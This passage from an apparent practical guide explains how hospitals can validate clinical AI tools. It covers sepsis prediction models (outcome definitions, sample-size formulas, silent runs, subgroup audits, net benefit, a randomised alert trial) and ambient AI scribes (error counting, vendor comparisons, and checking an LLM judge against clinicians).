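Next the hospital has to define exactly which patients count as having the condition, and from what moment. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system that retrained version 2 of the Epic model on local records and ran it in the background at nine hospitals from March to August 2024. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compares the same scores, from 198,494 encounters, with three definitions of sepsis that hospitals can compute from the record. Two of them are SEP-1, the basis of Medicare's quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis nationally.

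| Definition | Share of encounters | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The PPVs and warning times were calculated at thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity. SEP-1 gave the best AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, because it counted fewer than half as many cases. It also gave the longest warning, probably partly because it places sepsis onset later, at a median of 5.8 hours after arrival compared with 1.7 hours for the Adult Sepsis Event. A later onset gives the model more time to raise an alert beforehand.

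A hospital should choose the outcome definition closest to the decision the tool will inform, and fix it before computing an AUROC. If the alert is meant to prompt antibiotics, a definition built for national statistics is a poor fit, even if it is the easiest to extract. Definitions that depend on treatment need particular care. *The silent trial*, an evaluation of a model that reads kidney ultrasounds, counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. As the paper acknowledges, surgery also depends on the patient's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines.

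Someone should also read a sample of charts to check that the computer's labels match what a clinician would conclude. The Mass General Brigham team reviewed 35. Even if all 35 labels were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%, and much smaller error rates can distort the results.

### Whole stays or single predictions

A model of this kind produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays three days has nearly 300 scores. The evaluators must decide whether to judge each stay once or each score separately. Tuttle and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.62 at Tufts Medicine in Boston, and the difference came from this choice.

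The patient-level figure uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score in the whole stay. This favours the model in two ways. It doesn't count false alarms that a septic patient triggered days earlier. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

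The prediction-level figure is based on every hour of each stay, comparing the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, staff would face 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six at the patient level.

In a further test of what happens when staff can mute an alert for eight hours, as many hospitals allow, the AUROC fell to 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that looks false, and muting it can silence a later alert that would have come in time. The hospital should therefore test the model together with the muting rule it intends to use.

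The drop from encounter-level to prediction-level AUROC is not always so large. At Mass General Brigham the AUROC was 0.89 for whole encounters and 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. It's hard to say how much of the difference between the two hospitals' results comes from the model, because Tufts used it as Epic supplies it, Mass General Brigham had retrained its copy, and the two teams combined the hours of a stay differently. A hospital should compute both figures and give more weight to the one that matches how its staff will use the tool.

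The choice of patients matters as much. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank them below patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. A hospital that plans to use the alert only on its wards should test it only on admitted patients.

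### How many encounters are enough

Many published validation studies are too small, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024). The paper illustrates the danger with a simulated model that gave exactly the right risk of deterioration for COVID-19 patients, and checks its calibration in 100 random samples of 100 patients each. Among patients with a predicted risk of about 90%, the observed share who deteriorated ranged from about 60% to 100% across the samples, purely by chance.

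An old rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without. Riley and colleagues would rather have evaluators decide how precise the answer must be and work back to the sample size. The simplest calculation uses the observed-to-expected ratio, O/E, which is the number of cases that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means that the model is right on average. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the formula as

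n = (1 − f) / (f × SE²),

where f is the share of encounters with the condition and SE is the standard error of the natural logarithm of O/E. The formula works on the logarithm because a ratio cannot fall below zero, which makes its uncertainty lopsided.

For the invented hospital, f is 0.04. If the true ratio is 1, an SE of 0.051 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.90 to 1.11, which is narrow enough to detect over- or under-prediction of much more than a tenth. For that SE, the formula gives a sample size of 0.96 / (0.04 × 0.051²), or about 9,200 encounters, about 370 of them involving sepsis. With the 2,500 encounters given by the rule of thumb, the interval would run from about 0.83 to 1.21.

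O/E requires a predicted risk, and some products give only a score. In that case the hospital can plan around sensitivity instead:

n = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (f × SE²).

Here SE is the standard error of the sensitivity itself. To estimate a sensitivity of 0.60 to within five percentage points either way, SE has to be about 0.0255, which again requires about 9,200 encounters. The two results match only by coincidence of the chosen numbers. Both formulas have f in the denominator, so halving the frequency of the condition roughly doubles the number of encounters the hospital needs.

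Other measures may need more patients. In the COVID-19 example, the observed-to-expected ratio needed 423 patients, but the calibration slope needed 949. The slope shows whether the model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. Whittle and colleagues expect the slope to need the largest sample in most cases. The hospital should calculate a sample size for each measure it intends to report and use the largest. The free software pmvalsampsize does these calculations.

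Greater precision also takes more time and is not always worth it. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) proposes planning a study by estimating how much a given sample size is likely to improve the hospital's eventual decision. A large study adds little if existing evidence already shows that a tool is clearly useful or clearly useless. It adds the most when the evidence is balanced and the decision affects many patients.

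### Past records first

The easiest test is to run the tool on past encounters, because their outcomes are known. If a hospital has retrained the model, the test must exclude the training period, or the results will overstate how well the model predicts outcomes for new patients. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on encounters from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024.

Old records are also the best source of rare cases. The Manchester trusts could not measure sensitivity from a two-month run, because only about 1% of patients whose GP sends them for a chest X-ray have a lung cancer visible on it, and a diagnosis may take months. Bramley and colleagues instead linked the regional cancer registry to the X-ray archive and found 1,282 patients with lung cancer who had an X-ray reported as abnormal in the six months before diagnosis. The software marked a priority finding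 in 90.8% to 97.3% of them, depending on its settings. Because the sample excludes cancers that the original radiologist missed, it cannot show whether the software would catch them.

Testing on past records can also make a tool look more accurate than it will be in use. A blood sample drawn at 10:00 may produce a result at 11:30, but the record may list the result under 10:00. A test that uses the earlier time gives the model a result that nobody had yet. Later corrections and diagnoses added after discharge cause the same problem.

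### The silent run

A silent run avoids this problem because the tool works on live data and no clinician sees the output. In a silent run at Mass General Brigham, the model scored every adult in hospital every 15 minutes for more than five months, and the system stored the scores. The team plotted performance week by week and found no drift.

Hiding the tool's alerts from clinicians during validation also keeps the alerts from affecting the labels, because a visible alert can prompt the orders that cause a patient to be recorded as having sepsis.

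MetroHealth ran its model silently for nine months. At a threshold of 5, it would have raised fewer than 12 alerts a day in the emergency department. Among patients with suspected infection, it flagged 89.5% of those who later died or spent at least three days in intensive care, with a specificity of 68.4% and a PPV of 27%. Tarabichi compared these figures favourably with simple bedside scores such as qSOFA, but the results for those scores came from a different study with different patients. It would have been fairer to compute the bedside scores on MetroHealth's own encounters, which takes little extra work once the data is in hand.

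There is no standard way to run a silent trial. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports on a 2026 scoping review of silent trials in *Nature Health* and calls for clear international guidelines. Melissa McCradden, who leads the wider CANAIRI project, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly for evidence on clinical AI after development and found only 18 qualifying studies. They describe the silent phase as a bridge between development and use, and found that direct evidence from live use was limited and came mostly from radiology and richer countries.

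A mandatory silent run would delay the benefit of a good tool to patients. MetroHealth took about two years from planning to the end of its trial. A hospital can limit the delay by using the sample-size calculation to set the end date. The invented hospital would have the 9,200 encounters it needs after about three months.

A silent run cannot show how staff will respond to the tool. It also requires data storage, statistical skill and a clinician to lead it, which many hospitals lack.

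### What to measure

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures for models with a yes-or-no outcome against two criteria. The first is whether a model scores best on the measure by giving the correct probabilities. The second is whether the measure either reflects statistical performance alone or properly accounts for the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, and only the F1 score meets neither.

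The F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV into one number. The European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics strongly recommends it over plain accuracy for uncommon conditions (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*). Accuracy is worse, since a tool that never raises an alert would be 96% accurate at the invented hospital. But the F1 score of the tool being tested there is 0.21, and a manager can't tell from that number how many patients the tool finds or how many alerts staff must answer. A buyer can report the figures below instead.

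The AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is useful for comparing two products on the same patients, or one product with a simple bedside score. It cannot show whether either is worth using.

*Calibration.* If the tool's predicted risks for all 10,000 encounters add up to 500 cases and only 400 occur, the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is 0.8 and the tool overstates risk by a quarter. Epic's sepsis score is not meant as a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When a team at Mass General Brigham treated the scores as risks, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about five percentage points under the Sepsis-3 definition, which is large when only 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis. A hospital can instead divide the scores into bands and record how often patients in each band had the condition.

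Klontzas and colleagues point out that studies submitted to regulators commonly include about as many patients with the disease as without it, which keeps the sample small. If half its patients had sepsis, the hypothetical tool would have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 78% instead of 12.8%.

*Alerts per day.* The hypothetical tool raises 1,872 alerts in 100 days, or about 19 a day, of which two or three are true. If a nurse needs ten minutes for each alert, that is about three hours of work a day. This assumes one alert per encounter, and a tool that can alert more than once will take more time. At Mass General Brigham, 21.2% of encounters reached the balanced threshold of 9, or about 250 encounters a day across the nine hospitals.

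*Lead time* is the gap between the alert and the onset of the condition. The median at Mass General Brigham was 3.4 hours, but a quarter of the warnings came less than an hour ahead. It also helps to count the alerts that came before clinicians acted. At MetroHealth, 53.6% fired before the patient received antibiotics. If only half of the invented tool's 240 true alerts came before treatment, staff would answer 1,872 alerts, of which 120 (6.4%) could speed up care.

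A further check is to repeat the analysis with only the scores from before treatment, as Kamran and colleagues did at Michigan. Mass General Brigham's results held up when the team counted only scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. But for Sepsis-3, stopping at the first lactate test reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. In the paper's discussion, the team reports no significant loss before clinicians recognised sepsis, which fits the culture and antibiotic result better than the lactate result.

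### Auditing subgroups

A tool can work well on average and badly for some patients, so the hospital should calculate the main measures separately by age, sex, race, language and type of ward. At Tufts, where one threshold applied to everyone, the largest differences were between age groups.

| Age group at Tufts | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
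| 34 to 69 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |

The tool missed nearly two-thirds of the sepsis cases in the youngest group and raised false alarms for about a third of the patients without sepsis in the oldest group. The AUROC was highest for the youngest group (0.87) and lowest for the oldest (0.75), so a hospital that compared only AUROCs would have concluded that the tool worked best for young patients. One remedy is to set a different threshold for each age group, although that makes the alert harder to explain.

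Small subgroups are the main difficulty. The 35.2% sensitivity for young patients is based on 19 detected cases out of 54, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 48%. At Mass General Brigham, patients recorded as multiracial or of another race had 36 sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 definition and ten under SEP-1. If a group makes up a tenth of the invented hospital's encounters, it has about 40 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 60% could reflect a true value anywhere from 45% to 75%. Finding no significant difference between groups of that size is weak evidence that the tool is fair. The hospital can extend the run or combine its data with that of similar hospitals, and it should publish the number of cases beside every subgroup result.

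### Choosing the threshold

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more patient. Net benefit puts that judgement into the calculation. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives the formula

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts and n the number of encounters.

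In the formula, p is the risk at which a clinician would be undecided between acting and not acting. A doctor who would start a sepsis assessment at a 5% risk, but not below it, has a p of 0.05. That doctor would assess 20 patients to find one with sepsis, and so would accept 19 unnecessary assessments for each true case. The formula therefore counts each false alarm as 1/19 of a true case (0.05/0.95). The fraction is one-ninth at a p of 0.10 and about one-sixth at 0.15. The easiest way to get p from clinicians is to ask how many patients without the condition they would assess to catch one who has it. If the answer is N, p is 1/(N + 1).

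At a p of 0.05, the invented tool's net benefit is 0.024 − 0.1632/19, or 0.015, which is equivalent to finding 15 true cases per 1,000 encounters with no false alarms. At a p of 0.10 the net benefit is 0.006, and at 0.15 it is −0.005, so staff who place that value on their time would be better off without the alert. The table also shows the same tool at a higher alert threshold, where a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95 produce 160 true alerts and 480 false ones.

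| p | Net benefit, suggested threshold | Net benefit, higher threshold | Net benefit, treating everyone as flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.013 | −0.011 |
| 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.011 | −0.067 |
| 0.15 | −0.005 | 0.008 | −0.129 |

Using no alert has a net benefit of zero. The suggested threshold is slightly better for clinicians who are most worried about missing a case, and the higher one is better for the rest. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of p. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling its axes "benefit" and "preference" because many readers find the usual labels confusing.

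The net benefit of an alert reaches zero when p equals its PPV. For the invented tool that is 12.8%, so anyone who would act only at a higher risk should not use it at the suggested threshold. Comparing p with the PPV is a quick way to check any vendor's proposed threshold. At Mass General Brigham, the model's PPV never exceeded 50% even at very high scores, which helps explain why the decision curves showed a benefit only at low values of p.

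The formula counts every true alert in full, including those that arrive after the doctor has acted. If only the 120 early alerts count, the invented tool's net benefit at a p of 0.05 drops from 0.015 to 0.003, and at 0.10 it is negative. A hospital should calculate net benefit both with and without the late alerts.

Many evaluations don't set p and instead choose the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. Mass General Brigham chose its threshold of 9 this way. But maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity has the same effect as setting p equal to the share of patients with the condition. At the invented hospital, p would be 4%, which means accepting 24 false alarms for each case found, even though nobody there chose that trade-off. Whittle and colleagues add that a threshold from a purely statistical rule varies from one sample to the next, and they advise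 looking at a range of clinically acceptable thresholds.

The Manchester trusts handled the trade-off by showing it to clinicians. Bramley and colleagues built a spreadsheet that showed, for any set of findings, how many cancers the software would prioritise and how many X-rays would move up the queue. The figures below are for 13,802 X-rays, assuming that 138 showed cancer.

| Findings that trigger priority | Cancers prioritised | Other X-rays prioritised | Share of all X-rays prioritised |
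|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 125 | 1,365 | 10.8% |
| 32 | 132 | 2,855 | 21.6% |
| 41 | 134 | 5,100 | 37.9% |

Moving from 18 findings to 32 prioritises seven more cancers and 1,490 more X-rays without cancer, or about 210 for each extra cancer. Moving from 32 to 41 adds more than 1,000 X-rays without cancer for each extra cancer. The clinical group chose 32. A ratio of 210 to one would be unacceptable for a sepsis alert, but here a false flag only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays that they would read anyway. Too many flags would still defeat the purpose, because giving 38% of the X-rays priority does little for any patient in the queue.

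### Testing the effect on care

Good figures from a silent run show that the tool could help, but whether it does depends on how staff respond to it. The most reliable way to find out is to show the alert for some patients and hide it for others. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that MetroHealth did this in its main emergency department between August and December 2019.

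The trial included 598 patients, assigned to one of two groups by the last digit of their internal ID number. When the model's score crossed the threshold for a patient in the first group, a flag appeared on the department's display board and a pharmacist received a notification. For patients in the second group, the system recorded the alert without showing it to anyone. The hospital had already standardised its response to sepsis and trained staff for all patients, so the two groups differed only in the alert and what followed from it.

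| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Deaths in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) | 0.086 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) | 0.077 |

The p-value here is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect, and is unrelated to the p in net benefit. Patients whose alerts staff could see received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and spent more time alive and out of hospital. Total antibiotic use and fluid treatment did not differ between the groups, which addressed the committee's fear that an alert would lead to overtreatment.

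The trial did not establish that the alert saves lives. The differences in deaths favoured the alert but could be due to chance, and a trial would need about 800 patients in each group to detect a gap of that size reliably. *MetroHealth Has a Painstaking Process for AI Tool Validation* (Cheney, 2025) quotes Tarabichi as saying that MetroHealth "even showed decreased mortality in the hospital", a stronger claim than his own figures support.

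The trial also cannot separate the model's effect from the pharmacists'. The time from ordering antibiotics to giving them fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours, and a risk score does not speed up that step once a doctor has placed the order. A simpler trigger sent to the same pharmacists might have done nearly as well, but MetroHealth did not test one. Still, version 1 had performed poorly in other hospitals' accuracy tests, and here it was part of a change that helped patients. Tarabichi attributes the difference partly to restricting the model to the emergency department, but mostly to the trial measuring what the alert added to clinicians' care, whereas other studies had tested the model on its own.

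The design is easy to copy because the hospital already runs the model for every patient and only has to hide the output for half of them. If the alert requires a whole ward to change how it works, the hospital can switch it on in some wards first and compare them with the rest.

Comparing the months before and after launch is easier still, but much less reliable. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* warns that a new alert can lead staff to look harder for sepsis and record milder cases. The death rate among recorded cases then falls, even if no patient's outcome has changed.

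### Can local validation replace external validation?

Some medical AI researchers argue that hospitals and regulators should rely on repeated local validation instead of treating external validation as the standard of proof. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) make a related argument for the value of evaluating AI where it will be used.

A tool's good performance at one hospital is weak evidence of how it will perform at the next. The accuracy of Epic's Deterioration Index varied widely even among the hospitals of one health system. Validation results also become outdated as patients, laboratory equipment and clinical habits change. Once each hospital has retrained its own copy of a model, there is no single product for outsiders to validate, and a study of one copy is only indirect evidence about another.

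The main objection is that a single hospital may lack the data to judge the tool. The invented hospital has about 3,000 encounters a month, including 120 cases of sepsis. If the tool's true sensitivity stays at 60%, the monthly figure will usually vary between about 51% and 69% by chance alone. Over a year of monthly checks, there is a 46% chance that at least one result will fall outside that range, even though the tool's sensitivity has not changed. A hospital that retrains the model or changes the threshold each time will be responding to noise. A rural hospital with a tenth of the patients could not get a useful monthly figure.

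More data will not correct faulty labels. Suppose the invented hospital's sepsis definition captures all 400 real cases but also wrongly includes 1% of the 9,600 patients without sepsis, adding 96 false cases. The tool should flag these patients no more often than others without sepsis, so it flags about 16 of them, and its measured sensitivity falls from 60% to 52%. The hospital might then reject a tool that works as the vendor promised. Label errors can also make measured sensitivity too high, because patients with sepsis whom both clinicians and the tool miss are not counted as cases.

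Real definitions probably contain errors this large. Among emergency patients at Mass General Brigham who left without being admitted to the same hospital, Sepsis-3 labelled 374 as septic, while the Adult Sepsis Event labelled six. Some of the 374 may have gone to other hospitals, but doctors do not normally send patients with sepsis home.

These problems are reasons to use both external studies and local validation. A buyer needs external studies before it has access to the software, and only they are large enough to reveal failures in small groups of patients. A hospital uses local validation to decide whether the tool is worth switching on there, and at what threshold. For later checks, a hospital with few cases can combine several months of data or pool its results with hospitals that use the same version and definition. It should also decide in advance how large a drop in performance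 will lead it to act.

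## How to test scribes and other text-generating tools

A hospital can validate a sepsis score by checking whether each patient developed sepsis. It has no single correct version to check a scribe's draft note against, because two doctors who hear the same consultation will write different notes, and both may be good.

Scribes also make different kinds of errors. A scribe may invent a finding, such as a normal abdominal examination that nobody carried out. It may omit an allergy that the patient mentioned, put a husband's medication in his wife's note, or turn "no chest pain" into "chest pain". *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, adds that a draft can keep a patient's first answer even after the patient has corrected it. Some of these errors are trivial and others could kill, so one overall accuracy figure is of little use for judging safety.

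A language model can also write a different note each time it receives the same consultation. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT wrote three notes from each transcript. Only 53% of the clinical facts were correct in all three. A buyer should therefore put some recordings through the tool several times and count how often the clinical content changes.

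### Choosing the test consultations

A hospital can test scribes on real or acted consultations. Real ones require patients' consent, and the hospital cannot control what comes up in them. Acted ones let it include difficult cases on purpose, but actors may speak more clearly than patients do. It is reasonable to compare vendors on acted consultations first and then try the best product in real clinics, where doctors can at first keep writing their own notes, as in a silent run.

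Before anyone sees the tool's drafts, clinicians should list the facts that a safe note of each acted consultation must contain. Without this list, evaluators may overlook omissions, which are harder to notice than odd sentences.

Test recordings should cover the accents, languages and specialties the hospital serves. In a Veterans Health Administration study led by Ashok Reddy, 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five acted primary care visits. Thirty raters, who were not told who wrote each note, scored the human notes higher in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Federal Practitioner reported that the gap was wider in the visits with background noise or face masks, and that it reached 23.5 points out of 50 in a visit for back pain. Only one recording had background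 noise and only one had masks, so the study cannot separate the effect of the sound from that of the case. Contract terms also kept the researchers from reporting results by vendor, so a buyer cannot use the study to choose a product.

Testing needs separate recordings of consultations held through an interpreter, because a scribe can copy an interpreter's mistake into the note, where a reviewer who reads only the note cannot detect it. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, which compared six products in Canadian primary care, found that quality also suffered when several people spoke.

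Specialties differ in how much of the note comes from the conversation. Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, had two scribes record the same acted visits with 16 specialists. The average quality score was 32 out of 50 in cardiology and more than 41 in neurology, a difference that chance could explain. The doctors' comments are more useful. Neurologists liked that they could look at the patient while they talked, whereas cardiologists said their notes depend on earlier tests, which neither scribe could see. A cancer specialist complained that a draft listed the patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them.

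### Comparing vendors on the same consultations

In one of the best-documented selections, McLeod Health, a system of seven hospitals in North and South Carolina, tested four vendors in 2024 (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*). Staff wrote 15 scripts for common visits in family medicine, cardiology and general surgery, and added difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Three vendors recorded the visits live and the fourth worked from recordings. All four had to hand over their notes immediately and unedited, and McLeod removed the vendors' names before 25 clinical and administrative staff ranked the notes.

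Vendor 1 scored 57 points, vendor 2 scored 44 and vendor 3 scored 25. McLeod dropped the fourth vendor because of its price and contract terms. The top two then demonstrated their products inside Epic. Of the nearly 20 physicians who saw both demonstrations, 90% preferred vendor 2, and the IT reviewers agreed because it offered more functions, such as chart summaries and voice commands. McLeod cancelled a planned side-by-side trial and bought vendor 2's product.

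McLeod reasonably gave workflow a lot of weight, because doctors will not use a scribe that fits badly into their work. This weighting will often favour a scribe that comes with the EHR, whatever the quality of its notes. But the evaluators ranked notes by preference and did not count errors, so McLeod could not tell how much accuracy it was giving up. A hospital can avoid this problem by setting a maximum rate of serious errors and comparing workflow only among the vendors that stay within it.

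Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, found errors in the scribes' notes but gave them little weight. It sent the same two simulated recordings to every company that bid to supply scribes to the province's doctors, and clinicians reviewed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the clinicians' comments on the 20 approved vendors.

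| Error in at least one of the two notes | Approved vendors, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health | 17 |

Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. No criterion had a minimum, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still reach the pass mark of 371. Evaluators did not watch the vendors produce their notes. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. They had to describe their controls for bias but did not have to supply test results.

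Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores and to consider live demonstrations in future. It refused to give accuracy and security more weight because, it said, the scoring and the mandatory requirements together gave them enough.

### Counting errors and grading their severity

A hospital could copy Anderson and colleagues' method. They tested four commercial scribes and a free one on 14 recordings of acted visits, and compared each note with a list of key facts. Two clinicians then graded each error from 0 to 4 by the harm it could cause, where 2 or more meant moderate to severe harm.

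| Scribe | Key facts missing or wrong | Errors per note graded 2 or more | Note quality (9 to 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| B | 23.2% | 1.9 | 38.4 |
| C | 22.1% | 1.4 | 39.4 |
| D | 23.3% | 3.0 | 35.5 |
| E (free) | 46.1% | 6.2 | 32.3 |

Scribe A made the fewest errors, but scribe C made the fewest dangerous ones. With only 14 recordings, the differences in errors among the four commercial products could be due to chance, although the free one was clearly worse. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The only error clinicians graded as potentially fatal came from the free tool, which recorded a plan to admit a patient with sepsis and start antibiotics immediately as something the doctor would consider.

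About three-quarters of all errors were omissions. All five products got the same fact right only 36% of the time, so experience with one scribe is a poor guide to what another will miss.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a quicker method, which the University of California, Davis used in a two-month pilot in 2024. Doctors filled in a survey about drafts from their own clinics, which took a median of 38 seconds. It asked whether the draft left something out, invented something, wrongly included or misattributed something that was said, or showed bias, and how severe each error was on a scale from 0 to 5. Of 356 drafts, 18% had an omission, 11.5% an invention, 9.3% a wrong inclusion or misattribution, and 1.1% bias. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the doctor rated 4 or 5, meaning a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it.

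One method found a serious error in about one note in 19, while the other found an average of 1.4 potentially harmful errors per note even for the best product. The tools and cases differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how the evaluators looked for errors. The Davis doctors worked from memory, so they could not report that a draft omitted a detail they had forgotten. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the buyer knows how it was measured, and buyers should compare products only within the same test.

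### Rating the quality of a note

The quality scores in the table use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), on which a rater scores a note from one to five on each of nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and brevity. The veterans' study used a modified ten-item version with a maximum score of 50. The scale can detect problems that error counts miss, because a note can contain every fact and still be too long or disorganised for the next doctor to use.

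The PDQI-9 is a weak measure of safety because a clear layout can make up for a wrong dose in the total score. Scribe C scored significantly higher than scribe A even though A had fewer errors overall. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* reported that researchers at the scribe company Suki have argued that the scale fails to detect significant errors and omissions. Suki has a commercial interest in how buyers judge scribes, but the criticism fits these results. A hospital should report quality scores and graded errors separately.

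### What a 50-note pilot can detect

If a hospital's clinicians check 50 drafts and find no serious errors, the result is still compatible with a serious error in about 6% of notes. When the true share of drafts with a serious error is *p*, the chance of 50 clean drafts in a row is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.058. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When *n* notes contain no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/50, or 6%.

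| True share of notes with a serious error | Chance that 50 notes contain none |
|---|---|
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

A 50-note pilot will usually expose a very bad product but cannot show that a product is safe. To rule out a serious-error rate above 1%, the hospital needs about 300 notes with no serious errors. Filling in the forms would take a little over three hours in total at the speed of the Davis survey, but checking each draft against a recording would take far longer. The 300-note figure assumes that the notes are independent, so the hospital should spread them across many doctors and clinics.

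Ontario's test used only two recordings per vendor. A scribe that made a serious error in half of its notes would have had a one-in-four chance of making none in the test.

Comparing vendors on serious errors alone takes even more notes. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a product that makes serious errors in 5% of notes from one that makes them in 2.5%, a hospital would need about 900 notes from each. It can get a usable comparison from a much smaller sample by testing the products on the same recordings and counting errors of every grade.

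### A second language model as judge

Few hospitals can have clinicians read thousands of notes, so some evaluators use a second language model. The model receives the transcript, the draft note and written instructions, then lists the errors or scores the draft on a scale such as the PDQI-9. Running it on every note costs little, but the hospital first has to check its findings against those of clinicians.

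In this invented example, clinicians and a judge model have each assessed the same 200 notes.

| | Clinicians found a serious error | Clinicians found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge found a serious error | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Judge found none | 5 | 183 | 188 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the clinicians on 188 notes, or 94%. That sounds excellent, but a judge that passed every note would agree on 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

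κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94, or 0.896, so kappa is 0.044 / 0.104, or 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's sensitivity, which matters most for safety, is only 50%.

Two clinicians will not agree perfectly either, so the hospital should have a second clinician read the same notes and compare the AI judge's kappa with the one between the clinicians. Because serious errors are rare, the hospital can also plant some in clean notes, such as a changed dose or a deleted allergy, and count how many the judge finds. After that, clinicians can read every note the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. The hospital has to repeat the check whenever the judge's model changes.

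A judge that works from the scribe's own transcript cannot catch words the software misheard. If the transcript contains the wrong drug, the judge will mark that drug as correct. Anderson and colleagues found an average of 13.9 errors per transcript, about a fifth of which reached the note. At least some checks therefore need a transcript that a person has made from the recording.

### Time saved, clinician satisfaction and accuracy

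Vendors often present these results together, but a scribe can do well on one and badly on another. The clearest evidence is a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, Nabla (a rival scribe) or their usual way of working for two months.

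| Compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Physician task load, scale of 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |

Physicians using DAX Copilot reported a lighter load but saved no measurable time. They used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect might be larger for a doctor who used one all day. Physicians in both groups reported noticing clinically significant errors "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. These ratings are impressions and leave out any errors the physicians missed.

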